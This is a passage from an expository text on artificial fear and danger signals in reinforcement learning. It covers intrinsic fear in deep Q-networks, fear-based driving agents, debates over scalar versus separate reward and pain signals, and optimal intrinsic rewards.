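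Recordings suggest that the brain separates caution and optimism to some extent. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) found that new cues evoked strong dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum in mice. In the ventral striatum, cues had no effect until the mice learned to associate them with reward. But the tail also responded to rewards and neutral stimuli, so its activity isn't specific to danger.

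None of the 26 mice met a real threat, so their behaviour shows only how caution changes when nothing bad happens. Shen et al. discuss an earlier experiment in which mice got an unpleasant puff of air at some water ports. Mice without dopamine cells supplying the tail of the striatum retreated from the puffs at first, as normal mice did, but only the normal mice continued to avoid them. The dopamine signal may be necessary for learning to avoid a threat, or the mice without it may have got used to the puffs because they kept going back.

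## What does a learned fear penalty change?

Akiti and colleagues explained their mice's behavior with a prediction of threat, separate from any prediction of reward. Some designers of artificial agents also separate the two. They train a *fear model*, which predicts how likely a state is to lead soon to catastrophe, and subtract its output from the agent's reward. The fear model can still be needed when the catastrophe itself carries a large penalty, because an agent can forget both the catastrophe and its penalty.

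### How an agent forgets a disaster

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) found this problem in the *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each action. A DQN learns from a *replay buffer*, which usually holds the agent's recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, it collects no new examples of it, and newer experience pushes the old examples out of the buffer. Without those examples to keep them low, the network's estimates for the dangerous states drift as it learns about other states, until the agent repeats the fatal move.

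Keeping all past experience only slows this down. If 500 of a million stored steps are dangerous, about one in 63 training batches of 32 steps includes a dangerous step, and the share of dangerous steps keeps falling. An agent with a separate table entry for each state doesn't have this problem.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 (the bottom) and 1 (the top) and earns a reward equal to that position at each step. Each move shifts the player by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size, and going past either end is fatal. The best policy is to go right below a certain height and left above it. The DQN soon learned to avoid falling, but with further training it switched to always going right and walked off the top. Because the reward rises all the way to the edge, a network that has forgotten the fall will tend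 to predict that further right is better.

A self-driving car with this flaw would have to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember not to.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, keeps dangerous states in a separate store that never discards them. This is practical because catastrophes are rare. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent acts and adds each step to its ordinary replay buffer.
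2. When it reaches a catastrophe, it puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the *fear radius*.
3. It trains a second network, the fear model F, on batches that come half from each buffer. F learns to output 1 for danger and 0 for safety.
4. It trains the DQN towards a reduced target:

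target = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and λ is the *fear factor*, which sets the size of the penalty. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r − λ. The agent raises λ gradually from zero, which made training more stable.

The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to escape. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius in a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the bad runs, F signalled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, F often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which let the agent distinguish mild danger from certain failure.

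Training more often on catastrophes doesn't seem to be enough on its own. When Lipton and colleagues trained the DQN this way, without a fear model, it did no better than an ordinary DQN. In *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2025) also choose which experiences to replay by how threatening and unfamiliar they are. Their vehicles learned faster and succeeded more often, but the method also constrains the policy, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much the replay rule contributed.

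### What the penalty can cost

A fear penalty changes the reward, so it could lead the agent to a worse policy. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that an optimal policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. The best policy under the fear penalty then earns at most λε less average reward per step on the original task than that optimal policy, where λ is the weight of the penalty.

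The proof starts from the original best policy, which would incur at most λε in fear penalties. The best policy under fear must score at least as well after penalties, and its task reward can't be lower than its score, so its task reward is at most λε below the original policy's. It also spends at most a share ε of its time in danger. If it spent more, it would incur larger penalties than the original policy, without any higher task reward to offset them.

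With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 2, which is more than the agent could ever earn, so the guarantee is uninformative. Lipton and colleagues' robot barber example shows how this could happen. The robot gets more reward for a closer shave, and the best shave is just short of a cut. If a good barber spends much of its time within a few moves of a cut, a fearful one might not shave at all, and the theorem would still hold.

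### Tests on the hill and in games

Lipton and colleagues used a fear factor of 40 on the hill and 0.5 in three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe.

| Task | Fear radius | Result compared with an ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 5 | Stopped dying within 14 runs, while the DQN kept dying |
| Pole balancing | 20 | Far better |
| *Seaquest* | 5 | More reward, similar death rate |
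| *Asteroids* | 5 | More reward, fewer deaths |
| *Freeway* | 5 | Learned to score, while the DQN never did |

In *Seaquest*, the player swims underwater, shoots fish for points, and dies by hitting a fish or running out of oxygen. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the fearful agent may have accepted deaths in exchange for points. A fear penalty only lowers the value the agent assigns to dangerous actions, so the agent will still take them if the reward is high enough.

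In *Freeway*, intrinsic fear helped by giving the agent more frequent feedback, not only by preventing forgetting. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets points only for reaching the other side. The DQN explored at random and never got there in the time allowed, so it had no reward to learn from. The fear penalty gave the agent feedback about traffic before its first successful crossing.

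### The corridor with a fear penalty

In the corridor example, suppose F equals q, the probability of a trap, and the agent subtracts λF once when it enters. With λ = 180, going in is worth

20(1 − q) − 180q = 20 − 200q

Staying is worth 10, so the agent enters the corridor only when q is below 10/(20 + 180) = 0.05. The agent that considered only its worst tenth of outcomes had the same threshold, and the two agents value the corridor identically for q up to 0.1. A risk-neutral agent would also behave this way if the designer scored the trap at −180.

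For a single decision, the fear penalty works like an ordinary negative reward. It is added to the agent's other rewards, so a large enough reward outweighs it. If the good corridor were worth 2,000, this agent would go in even at q = 0.9. But the fear model changes how the agent learns, because it keeps a record of past disasters and penalises the agent a few steps before the next one.

λ is hard to interpret as the penalty for a single catastrophe, partly because the fear penalty applies at every step in the danger zone. If the agent takes five steps to cross the zone and F is 0.1 at each, the penalties total 0.5λ for what may be a single 10 per cent risk.

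F also isn't a true probability, because the agent trains it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. Suppose dangerous states make up 1 per cent of experience, and a certain kind of state leads to catastrophe 5 per cent of the time. Equal sampling multiplies the odds of danger by 99, so F would be about 0.84 for that state. In the corridor, the same distortion would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0006.

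Intrinsic fear also needs examples of catastrophes that have already happened. The designer has to recognise these catastrophes afterwards, but doesn't have to know in advance what causes them. Needing such examples is a modest requirement in a simulator with resets, but an agent that can't be reset would have to fall into a trap to get its first example of one.

### Fear learned from examples

Another approach is to train the fear model on examples before the agent starts exploring. Sanchez, Sahin and Heard (2024), in *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with an external memory on images from an empty grid room. They then penalised an agent in other grid worlds according to how closely its view resembled a remembered danger.

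The learned fear did not always transfer to other worlds. In a world with moving obstacles, the agent learned to avoid danger when the memory network's accuracy was between 68 and 95 per cent, but not when it was 100 per cent. The researchers think the perfectly accurate network had learned details specific to the empty room. In a world with lava, which was less similar to that room, the agent learned to avoid danger in a run with 72 per cent accuracy but not in one with 80 per cent.

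This fear signal shortened agents' lives in the simulated street because its small, constant penalty added up the longer they stayed alive. In 2025, Sanchez and colleagues changed the network to compare the agent's last three views with remembered sequences, so it can distinguish walking towards the road from just seeing it. They also made the penalty apply only when the network's confidence in a match exceeds a threshold.

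The training set had 38 dangerous examples and 38 safe ones. In each dangerous example, the agent started in a safe place and approached the road within three actions. In the safe examples, it took three actions in any other direction. The agent then explored the street using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with up to 150 steps per episode. The table shows averages over 1,000 episodes in each of five runs.

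| Fear signal | Episode length (steps) | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier signal, single images | 60.8 ± 18.5 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 128.7 ± 9.1 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135.4 ± 10.9 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108.0 ± 6.5 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

Average task reward stayed near zero in every condition, so none of these agents learned to do the task. The task is solvable, since an earlier method that started with optimal policies averaged 0.769. The fear penalty changed only episode length. The low threshold lengthened episodes by about 14 steps and the middle threshold by about 20, while the high threshold shortened them by about 7.

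Longer episodes don't necessarily mean better performance, because an agent that reached the goal quickly would also have short episodes. In one run with the threshold at 0.25, the agent moved to a place where the penalty was zero and avoided any view that resembled danger. The experiment gives some evidence that a few examples can teach avoidance, but not that they help an agent explore usefully.

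Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may extend their fear to harmless features of a situation. The table gives this comparison little support, because the middle threshold produced the longest episodes and its margin of error overlaps with that of the low threshold. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for such comparisons. It models seven disorders, fixes the tests for them in advance, and runs ten random seeds and four control conditions.

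Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to good examples as well as bad ones. A demonstrator supplies a short sequence of views and a value v, which is negative for something to avoid and positive for something to approach. If the agent's confidence p in a match exceeds the threshold, it adds

α × v × p

to the task reward, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, v = −1 and a threshold of 0.6, a match of 0.5 costs nothing and a match of 0.7 costs 0.7. Agents with this signal had longer episodes both in the street, where the researchers used 26 demonstrations, and in a car-racing game.

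These agents can learn a fear penalty for a trap without having fallen into one, but only if someone else supplies examples. They can't unlearn the penalty, because the researchers freeze the memory before exploration begins. A larger task reward can outweigh a mistaken penalty, but harmless visits don't change it.

### Other agents with emotions

Researchers had tried many kinds of artificial fear before these. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, reviewed 52 papers on agents with emotion-like signals. Some of the fear signals they describe are:

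- a separate value function that the agent updates when it is punished
- the worst value the agent has ever assigned to an action in that state
- the disappointments the agent foresees when it simulates its next steps
- a combination of pain and novelty

A record of the worst past value can't fade as a DQN's estimates do, but later good experience can't improve it either. The combination of pain and novelty came from a robot that learned how its internal signals should affect navigation. One signal increased with both and slowed the robot down, and the researchers named it "fear" only afterwards.

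Emotions also affect these agents in different ways. Many, including Lipton's and Sanchez's, add emotion to the reward. Others use fear to change the learning rate or the discount. The social robot Maggie includes fear in its state, so it learns separate action values for when it is afraid. These designs are hard to compare because researchers disagree about how to turn psychological ideas into mathematics. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) still find no clear framework for giving AI systems emotions of their own.

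A fear signal can also come from people's bodies. *Visceral Machines* (2018) trains part of an agent's reward on human physiological responses to driving situations. A driver often becomes nervous before losing control, so the agent can get a warning without having to crash.

### Fear and curiosity on the road

Much of the recent work on artificial fear concerns self-driving cars. One system, FNI-RL, combines expected harm and uncertainty into a fear signal. During training, an adversary tries to maximise this signal by creating difficult situations. NTU (2024), the Singapore university whose engineers helped develop FNI-RL, reports that the system had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs in ambiguous situations.

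Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, add curiosity to such a system, but not as a reward. Their agent, SAGE, calculates fear as

fear = β × predicted probability of a violation + (1 − β) × model uncertainty

where β sets the balance between the two. As in intrinsic fear, the agent subtracts a multiple of this from its value target. It also adjusts the multiple automatically, raising it when average fear is above a chosen level and lowering it when fear is below.

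The agent's curiosity is the error in its latest prediction of what would happen next. The larger the error, the lower the fear level at which an expert takes over. Suppose this limit falls from 0.7 in familiar traffic to 0.3 in very unfamiliar traffic. A car with a fear of 0.5 would keep driving in familiar traffic but hand over control in very unfamiliar traffic. Unfamiliarity therefore makes this agent more cautious, whereas an exploration bonus would make it bolder.

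Hu and colleagues use the uncertainty part of the fear signal to represent the agent's ignorance, but they calculate it by averaging the spread that each of several models predicts. As in the earlier slot-machine example, that average measures randomness in outcomes rather than ignorance. The agent may therefore fear noisy traffic that it understands well and miss dangers its models have never learned about.

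SAGE nevertheless did well on 100 test scenarios based on recorded traffic. In the adversarial version, other cars behaved more dangerously than in the recordings. The table shows collision rates, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Normal traffic (%) | Adversarial traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no fear | 21.2 | 43.8 |
| TD3, no fear | 20.6 | 46.6 |
| FNI-RL | 12.4 | 29.0 |
| SAGE | 8.8 | 13.2 |

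Both fear-based systems also completed more of the routes, at slightly lower speeds, so they didn't avoid collisions just by staying still. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because SAGE also learned from an expert who took over in dangerous moments during training, and FNI-RL trained against its adversary.

In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) object that FNI-RL's fear depends only on the current state, so it is the same whether the car is about to brake or accelerate. Lipton and colleagues' penalty partly avoids this problem because it depends on the state that follows the action. Rong and colleagues instead simulate the next few moments of traffic and use the resulting fear to limit which actions the car may take, not just to lower its reward.

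## Can one number stand for both reward and danger?

Most of the fear signals in the previous section became part of the reward, so a large enough gain can outweigh them. Some researchers argue that danger should be kept separate from reward. They doubt that a single number can express every goal, or that an agent can learn safely if it tracks only the total.

### When one number is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the assumption, mentioned earlier, that one number can express any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A single reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms:

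1. Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (*completeness*).
2. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (*transitivity*).
3. If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate (*independence*).
4. If it prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana (*continuity*).
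5. Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount (*temporal γ-indifference*).

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They are enough to give each whole history a score whose average the agent maximises. Each change in the score could count as a reward, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom allows a reward that depends only on the latest step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that such rewards fit many existing planning and learning algorithms.

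Aversion to risk can break the fifth axiom. In one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose whichever number it didn't get before, so that its total is always 1. A single reward number can represent this kind of risk aversion if it depends on the first result as well as the latest step, but not if it depends on the latest step alone.

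In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued more broadly that maximising a single reward could give rise to intelligence and all its abilities. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles, for example, might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help. The four researchers also argued that one reward can weigh several objectives against each other.

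### Harm that no gain can offset

Continuity is the axiom that danger is most likely to break. In the corridor example, if the designer scores the trap at −M, the agent goes in when q, the probability of a trap, is below

10 / (20 + M)

If the penalty M is a million, the threshold is about one in 100,000, but no finite penalty brings it down to zero. A designer might want the agent to refuse any risk of a trap, however small, but still enter a corridor that is certainly good, and no single reward can express that preference.

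Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) use this type of preference as one of their objections in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues. They call it *lexicographic* because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. The agent compares its options by danger first and looks at reward only to break ties.

Few designers would want an agent like this if they thought through the consequences. Almost every action carries some tiny risk, so ties in risk would be rare and reward would rarely affect the agent's choices. People who say that nothing is worth dying for still cross the road to buy milk. They probably mean something closer to a very large penalty, which satisfies the continuity axiom.

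### A limit on harm

Designers can also set a limit on harm. In a *constrained* problem, the agent has to

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ b

where b is the limit and cost is a separate number, such as damage to a robot. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, suggest that animals can trade some harms against reward but should treat others, such as severe tissue damage, as fixed limits. They list how to test this as an open question.

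Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can break the independence axiom. If the agent may accept at most a 5 per cent chance of ending up in a trap and q is 0.08, it has to stay out of the corridor. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the door is locked. A plan to enter if the door is unlocked carries only a 4 per cent risk overall, so the agent adopts it, although the corridor is as dangerous as before.

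Even so, an ordinary reward that gives damage the right weight can often produce the same result. The table shows three routes a delivery robot could take, each scored as the reward minus the weight times the damage.

| Route | Reward | Average damage | Score at price 3 | Score at price 10 | Score at price 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 16 | 0.25 | 15.25 | 13.5 | 8.5 |
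| Fast | 20 | 1 | 17 | 10 | −10 |

If the limit on average damage is 0.25, the middle route is best. A robot that maximises its score will choose that route if the penalty per unit of damage is between about 5.3 and 24.

To work out this range, the designer has to know how much damage each route does, but that may be unknown when learning starts. The robot could instead start with a penalty of zero and, after each trip, raise it by the amount the damage exceeded the limit. If every trip does the average damage for its route, the robot takes the fast route eight times before the penalty is high enough. This method works if the robot only gets dented on those trips, but not if a fall could destroy it.

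Sometimes no penalty will make the robot choose the best plan. With a limit of 0.4, the best plan is to take the fast route on one trip in five and the middle route on the rest, for an average reward of 16.8. At a penalty of 5.33, the two routes have the same score, so the robot has no reason to prefer this mixture to taking the fast route every time. If the penalty is slightly higher or lower, it takes a single route on every trip. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Csaba Szepesvári that it is generally impossible to turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

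The limit also applies only to the average risk. At q = 0.3, an agent allowed a 5 per cent risk of a trap does best by entering the corridor at random with a one-in-six chance. Its average risk is then 5 per cent, but it faces a 30 per cent risk whenever it enters.

### Keeping the numbers apart

Vamplew and colleagues also object that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose the robot has a fourth route with a reward of 16.5 and damage of 0.4. If the robot has to commit to one route and the damage limit is 0.4, this route is the best choice. But no weight on damage gives it the highest score, because it beats the middle route only at weights below 3.3 and the fast route only at weights above 5.8.

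A more practical argument for storing reward and damage separately is that priorities change. A robot that has stored both for each route can adjust immediately when the weight on damage changes. If it has stored only combined scores, calculated with a weight of 3, it has to learn new ones. In longer tasks, the best later actions also depend on the weight, so Vamplew and colleagues recommend learning policies for many possible trade-offs in advance.

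Separate numbers for reward and danger also help people supervise an agent, because they can see which trade-off it made and correct it. In one of Vamplew and colleagues' examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. An AI system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could recognise that it doesn't know the right trade-off, and shut down or ask a person.

Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is weaker. They note that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and that the brain values food more when an animal is hungry. They conclude that no single reward could cover both pain and hunger. But a reward can depend on the animal's state, including its hunger, so one number could still reflect these changes. The evidence does suggest that brains use several signals. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a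 single reward might also develop separate internal signals, but they think designers should build them in.

### Fear that grows with uncertainty

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues tested a design that keeps a separate prediction of pain. The design combines two systems that psychologists distinguish in animals. The *instrumental* system learns from the consequences of actions, and the *Pavlovian* system produces automatic responses to cues, such as backing away from something that predicts pain.

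The instrumental system learns ordinary action values Q from rewards and punishments together. The Pavlovian system learns only from punishments, and predicts how much pain will follow from each state. The agent combines them as follows:

score(s, a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω pain(s), if a is a withdrawal action

score(s, a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a), otherwise

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much fear influences the agent. Suppose going forward has a Q of 0.5, retreating has a Q of 0.3, and the predicted pain is 0.4. With ω = 0.1, going forward scores 0.45 and retreating 0.31, so the agent will probably go forward. With ω = 0.5, the scores are 0.25 and 0.35, so it will probably retreat.

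In the flexible version, ω depends on how uncertain the agent is:

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Ω is a running average of the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, and κ sets how strongly fear responds to it. Fear therefore has more influence while outcomes are surprising and less once the agent can predict them.

Mahajan and colleagues first tested this in a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal and a punishment of 0.1 on each painful square. One move in ten went sideways by accident. They measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps over 1,000 episodes, averaged over 10 runs.

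| Weight on fear | Total pain | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than at 0.5 | Fewer than at 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Least of the three fixed weights | More than at 0.1 |
| 0.9 | High | Many |
| Flexible | Almost as little as at 0.5 | Far fewer than at 0.5 or 0.9 |

At a fear weight of 0.9, fear made the agent lose track of the goal and wander. An episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, so wandering longer brought more pain. In a second grid with three routes, fear reduced pain up to a weight of about 0.7. Above that, both pain and travel time could rise.

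The flexible weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero, because the accidental moves kept causing prediction errors. This fear system therefore stays active in response to randomness that the agent already understands. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

The agent also isn't cautious from the start. Its pain predictions and uncertainty estimate both begin at zero, so fear has no influence until something has surprised and hurt the agent. In the corridor, the fear system would give no warning before the agent went in. If the trap gives a reward of 0 forever, the system would not register pain afterwards either.

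The agent starts with some inborn knowledge, because the researchers trained its withdrawal actions beforehand in the same grid, using only punishments. One reviewer objected that a real agent would have to face a lot of danger to learn these actions. Mahajan and colleagues reply that this learning could have happened through evolution.

### What too much fear costs

Fear can keep an agent from discovering that a painful route is worthwhile. Mahajan and colleagues built a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right. The route to the right involved at least 0.5 in pain, so it was only slightly better overall. An agent without the fear system chose the two sides about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear increased, agents explored the right side less, and their value estimates for the squares leading to the larger reward stayed low.

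Mahajan and colleagues see this as a benefit, because the agent limits its losses by giving up a larger reward that comes after pain. Giving up a slightly better reward is sensible if the pain might lead to permanent injury. But if the punishments already reflect all the harm, the frightened agent counts the same pain twice, once in Q and once in its fear.

Another simulation imitated chronic pain. The agent started in a painful place and could either move towards a goal or stay still. With a constant weight on fear, it struggled to leave and accumulated more pain by staying still. The flexible agent overcame its fear and reached the goal. In the first grid, the flexible agent also adapted better when the researchers moved the reward halfway through training.

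### People and virtual jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for flexible fear in 28 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. A jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours, and the participant either touched it or pulled their hand back. The wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock. For two colours, the right choice avoided a shock 80 per cent of the time throughout the experiment. For the other two, shocks came half the time whatever the participant did, until the right choice began to help halfway through the 240 trials.

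Participants received about 89 shocks on average, fewer than the 120 expected from guessing. The researchers had predicted that people would withdraw too readily, and that they would do this less as outcomes became more controllable. Direct tests of people's choices and reaction times found no statistically significant evidence of either effect.

The researchers next compared four models. The table gives a measure of how badly each would predict new data, so lower is better.

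| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from shocks | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| Plus a constant preference for one action | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| Plus fear with a fixed weight | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| Plus fear with a flexible weight | 7,864 | 12,206 |

The flexible model fitted best, but adding a constant preference, which for most people was for touching the jellyfish, improved the fit most. Adding fear with a fixed weight made little difference. The evidence for flexible fear is therefore indirect. Uncertainty also only fell during the experiment, so practice or boredom, rather than the falling uncertainty, could have weakened people's fear. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain in the second half.

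### Separate learners for reward and pain

*Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) had earlier proposed a different kind of separation. Its MaxPain algorithm learns "what to do" and "what not to do" in parallel. One learner predicts future reward if the agent acts as well as possible, and the other predicts future pain if the agent acts as badly as possible. The agent then combines the two predictions to choose an action.

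Suppose stepping off a ledge carries a penalty of 10 and the discount is 0.9. An ordinary Q-learner that has learned about the ledge attaches no penalty to the squares beside it, because its estimates assume it will never step off. MaxPain's second learner predicts a pain of 9 for moving onto a square at the edge, and about 3.5 for a move nine steps earlier. This leaves the agent a margin for mistakes, but it also makes harmless squares near the ledge look bad.

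MaxPain made early exploration much safer in a grid world and in a version of a standard task where a weak car has to climb a hill. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) extends the approach to neural networks and a simulated wheeled robot in a maze. The extended version also stores experience for the two learners in separate buffers, much as Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear stores dangerous states separately.

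*On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025) finds a similar advantage in grid worlds that change over time. Agents with separate best-case and worst-case learners did better there than agents with a single value, because one set of predictions could grow while the other shrank.

But these designs both separate reward from pain and plan for the agent's worst actions. Gaskett's rule, discussed earlier, allows for the agent's own bad actions while keeping a single value. Comparing MaxPain with an ordinary Q-learner therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from separating reward from pain.

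Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning*, compared a slightly modified MaxPain with a single-value learner and their own model, OVaRLAP. Hitting a wall gave a punishment of 1, and two goals gave rewards of 1 and 2. OVaRLAP learned from good and bad surprises through separate connections but combined them into one value. It also applied what it learned on one square to nearby squares, which the other two methods did not. Early in training, it avoided punishment and found rewards more efficiently than they did. An agent's early safety may therefore depend more on how well it generalises from its first few punishments than on whether it keeps punishment separate from reward.

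### Does separation do the work?

Separating reward from pain changes nothing if the agent's policy and the weight on pain stay the same. Suppose a policy leads to an average future reward of 12 and an average future pain of 3, and pain has a weight of 2. The total is 6, whether the agent learns the two amounts separately or learns a single number for reward minus twice the pain. A separate pain system can help only if the agent uses it differently, for example by changing the weight on pain, linking pain to withdrawal or planning for worse actions.

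Mahajan and colleagues compared their fear agents with an ordinary single-reward Q-learner in grid-world tests, but they didn't tune the Q-learner's penalty for pain or try making it larger. A reviewer of the study expected that a larger penalty, which is a simpler change, would probably reproduce the results. Mahajan and colleagues accepted that it might produce similar behaviour, and said they don't argue that a separate fear system is necessary.

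The researchers gave the flexible agent another advantage by searching for good settings for it in each grid. They claim only that some settings reduce the conflict between safety and efficiency. In a fairer test, they would search just as carefully for the best penalty for a single-reward agent and give that agent the same inborn withdrawal actions.

The jellyfish experiment did include a fitted single-value learner, in the second row of the table. Shocks were the only outcome, so fitting how consistently people chose the better action also accounted for how much they disliked shocks. Adding flexible fear still improved the predictions. This is some evidence that people's withdrawal responses don't come entirely from the values of their actions, but it doesn't show that those responses make people safer.

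The strongest argument for keeping reward and danger separate is probably that it preserves the memory of pain. If a painful step leads to a large reward, an ordinary learner may store only a good total, while a separate system keeps a record of the pain. Mahajan and colleagues call this record "un-erasable" because later rewards can't cancel it, but it does fade with harmless experience. At their learning rate of 0.1, the prediction of pain in a given state falls to about a tenth of its size after 22 visits if no pain occurs there and none is expected afterwards. An agent that stays away makes no such visits, so its prediction of pain persists, much as the timid mice stayed afraid.

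People can also stay afraid of something despite many chances to learn that it is safe. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*, participants gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. They avoided it less as the task went on, but still avoided it strongly at the end of 324 trials in which nothing bad had happened. They also avoided it less when the reward for approaching was high, so they were weighing their fear against the reward.

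## Would evolution or a designer give an agent an inborn fear?

Mahajan and colleagues gave their agents ready-made withdrawal actions and suggested that, in animals, evolution could have done the training. Evolution keeps whatever leaves the most descendants, just as a designer keeps whatever does best at the task, so an inborn fear should appear only where an agent does better with it than without it.

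### The optimal reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a search problem. They put a candidate reward function r into a new agent, which then spends its life learning in an environment drawn at random from those it might face. A *fitness function* F scores the whole life, for example by counting meals or children. The *optimal reward function* is

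r* = the r that maximises E[ F(life of an agent that learns from r) ]

where E averages over environments and luck. The agent learns only from r and never sees F, much as an animal learns from pleasure and pain and not from its number of grandchildren. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an animal's reward signals come from its own nervous system, not from the outside world, so evolution is free to shape them.

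The search for an optimal reward includes fitness itself as a candidate, so the optimal reward can't do worse than rewarding the agent with fitness directly. It does better when the agent is limited in some way.

Singh and colleagues' clearest example is a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's location. It learns a model of the world and can plan any distance ahead, but the model uses only what the bird senses at that moment, so the bird can't keep track of which corridors it has just found empty.

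With a reward only for eating, the bird ate 1.1 worms on average in a life of 10,000 steps. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The researchers then searched over rewards of the form

r = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is 0 for an action it has just repeated and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago. With the best weights, a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, the bird ate 408.7 worms.

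### Why an unlimited planner needs no other reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm and varied how far ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. At intermediate depths, the best reward sometimes helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm, no reward worked better than the one for eating.

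They also tested the hidden-worm version over 200,000 steps with an added bird that tracks where the worm could be and plans for changes in its beliefs, as a Bayes-adaptive planner does. That bird ate about 1,150 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with about 745 for the limited bird with its best reward.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent never gains from a reward other than fitness. This is true almost by definition for an ideal Bayesian planner whose prior matches the environments it may face. A reward affects fitness only through what the agent does, and when its reward is fitness, this planner already does whatever has the highest expected fitness. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly argue that a person who fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants, but that everyone else benefits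 from also wanting food and sex.

The same reasoning applies to fear. Suppose an agent looks two steps ahead, and stepping onto a smooth slope means sliding for three steps and then falling to its death. The agent doesn't foresee the fall until it's too late to turn back, so an inborn penalty for stepping onto smooth slopes could save its life. An agent that looks five steps ahead and knows how slopes work gains nothing from the penalty, and does worse with it if some smooth slopes are safe. Limited memory can also make inborn fear useful, as with the networks in Lipton and colleagues' experiments that forgot past disasters.

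### What the searches found

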